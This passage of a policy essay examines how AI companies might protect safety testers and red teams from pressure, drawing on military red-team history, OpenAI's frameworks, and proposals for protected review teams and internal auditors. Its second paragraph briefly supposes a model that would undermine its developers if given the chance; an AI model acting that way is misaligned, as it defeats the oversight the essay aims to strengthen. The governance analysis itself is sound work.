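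Criminal courts also give the accused the benefit of the doubt, but a safety reviewer with serious doubts should usually favour the public and delay the release. A delayed model might have helped people, however, and Caputo concedes that resources spent on safety are not available for delivering those benefits. A reviewer therefore cannot stop a release over every doubt.

A trial determines what happened and then ends, whereas a safety review forecasts what millions of users, and perhaps the model itself, will do, and its conclusion can change with the next update. Honest testers will disagree about such forecasts, so a low risk rating is weak evidence that company leaders applied pressure. Testers can find out whether a trick works by trying it fifty times, but they have no comparable test for whether a model would undermine its developers if it got a good chance.

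Forecasts have one advantage over verdicts because later events can show them to be wrong. A company could date every risk rating and compare it with what users and researchers discovered after release. If ratings from the last week before a launch proved too low more often than earlier ones, the directors would have a sign of pressure without any tester having to report it. The cause might be haste instead of fear, which the directors would also want to know about.

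Military rules are public law, whereas a company can rewrite its own rules. Legislatures sometimes weaken protections, as Congress did in 2019, but they vote in public and soldiers can still appeal. Not For Private Gain (2026) compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. The older framework covers models that only staff use and commits OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of danger. The newer one omits that commitment and mostly covers models released to outsiders. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer, weaker framework.

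OpenAI's agreement with California is closer to public law, because a court can enforce it. But the California Attorney General can charge the nonprofit for outside experts only when they review certain listed matters, such as a change in the company's control or mission, and the list does not include doubtful safety findings.

The hardest difference to design around is that testers need to know the model well, whereas court members should start a trial knowing nothing about the case. Testers have to ask developers what changed in training, or which safeguard is missing from the test version. People who talk every day often become friends, and it is harder to write a blunt report about a friend's work.

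### What military red teams learned about distance

Military red teams have faced this problem for decades. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) calls the Pentagon's record with them "mixed at best" and attributes much of the difficulty to a trade-off between independence and interaction. The bureaucracy may capture a red team, or the team may compromise its own independence by trying to guess what its sponsor wants. If the team stays too far away, it becomes just another outside critic.

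Some missile defence red teams were too distant from the programme. Some hardly spoke to the designers, and their descriptions of possible enemy countermeasures tended to have little effect. In another project, small groups of young officers and civilian engineers built countermeasures without any classified information about the American system. Several of these countermeasures worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the project had much impact.

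The navy did better with a programme that has looked for weaknesses in its missile submarines since the early 1970s. According to the Defense Science Board, the reviewers had stable funding, access to the submarines' details and freedom to criticise. They answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order corrections. This is probably the best military model for an AI red team, because it lets reviewers work closely with the engineers while staying independent of the project manager.

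The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes a non-binding doctrine note that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2016, which advises that red teams be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence staff. Under the note, different people should approve the two groups' reports, even when both groups study the same problem. A company could adopt separate approval without physically separating its teams, by giving the manager who approves a launch no part in approving the red team's report.

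Red-team doctrine does not try to make the team independent of the commander. Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012), by the director of a red team that worked for the head of the Marine Corps, attributes a team's value to its independence, its freedom to challenge the organisation, and the commander's trust. Unlike court members, who need protection from the commander, a red team relies on the commander to protect it from everybody else. That protection lasts only as long as the people at the top want it. The army closed its headquarters red team in 2011 and its red-team school in 2021.

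*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes how a red team can fail even when nobody puts pressure on it. Gerber served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. The team questioned the command's planning assumptions that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power and that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The planners acknowledged both doubts, but nothing required them to present the alternatives to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

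Gerber wants commanders to hear red-team findings routinely, and planners to write down why they set any of them aside. American intelligence agencies have had a similar rule for alternative views since 2015. At an AI company, the rule would require anyone who dropped a tester's finding before it reached the chief executive to record the reason and sign it.

### Independent agencies and internal auditors

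Caputo proposes protecting review teams inside the company in the way American law protects independent agencies. The board would ratify appointments to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Preparedness team, and members of both groups would be protected from removal. A separate fund, independent of the company's growth, would pay for their work. These measures would protect the testers, to whom OpenAI and Anthropic offer the least protection.

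But protection against removal does little if management can dissolve the whole team, so the board would have to approve any reorganisation as well as any dismissal. It can even be unclear whether a team still exists, as in the dispute Constantin describes over OpenAI's Preparedness team. American courts have also become less friendly to independent agencies, partly on the ground that such agencies weaken an elected president. Caputo replies that a government serves the public, whereas a company's aims can diverge from the public's, so the case for independence is stronger inside a company. He still considers outside regulation necessary, because no internal design can replace democratic oversight.

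Schuett proposes a team with a different job. Its internal auditors would check how well the company manages risk and report directly to the board, while keeping management informed. Management could not interfere, and the auditors could tell the board if anyone refused them a document. The team might start with a head and two others, working on projects of two to four weeks. They could sit in on meetings, recalculate a risk estimate, or ask an engineer to break a safety policy to see whether anyone noticed.

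Such a team could look for pressure, as the defence lawyer does. Its head could also serve as the examiner when a tester complains, since Schuett already sees internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers. In a survey of 51 experts, 86 percent thought that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have internal auditors. The survey only measured opinion, though, and Schuett admits that there is little evidence of the benefits. Studies from other industries link internal audit to better fraud prevention and financial performance, but these are rather different from noticing that a model is dangerous.

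Caputo's proposal would protect the people who make a finding, and Schuett's would complement it by giving the board its own way to check how they made it. Three auditors could examine only a small part of a large safety staff's work, but if they chose that part themselves, managers could not prepare for it.

### Why executives might keep the final decision

The best reason to leave release decisions with executives is that executives are accountable for the results. Directors can dismiss a chief executive whose model causes a disaster, and the company may have to pay for the damage. A tester with a veto would be blamed for a bad release but get little credit for a good one, and so would probably block releases too often. Executives can also consider things the tester doesn't see, such as whether the older model already on sale has the same fault.

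A veto also makes people more tempted to change a finding. If a "high" rating automatically stops a launch, everyone with money in the launch has a reason to want a lower one. Executives have less reason to interfere with the rating if they can release the model anyway with a signed explanation. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted leaders to consider red-team findings seriously without having to accept them.

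This argument is weaker for the worst risks, because executives are not accountable for all of the harm. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for, and most of the victims would have no connection to the company. Being accountable for the outcome also doesn't justify controlling the safety review's findings, just as it didn't justify letting commanders choose the jury.

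Executives can therefore keep most release decisions without controlling the testers' ratings, careers or reports. For models that could cause mass casualties, executives should also need the consent of a board committee like OpenAI's. At OpenAI, the chief executive would then have to persuade committee members Kolter and Christiano, who don't work for him, rather than a tester on his staff.
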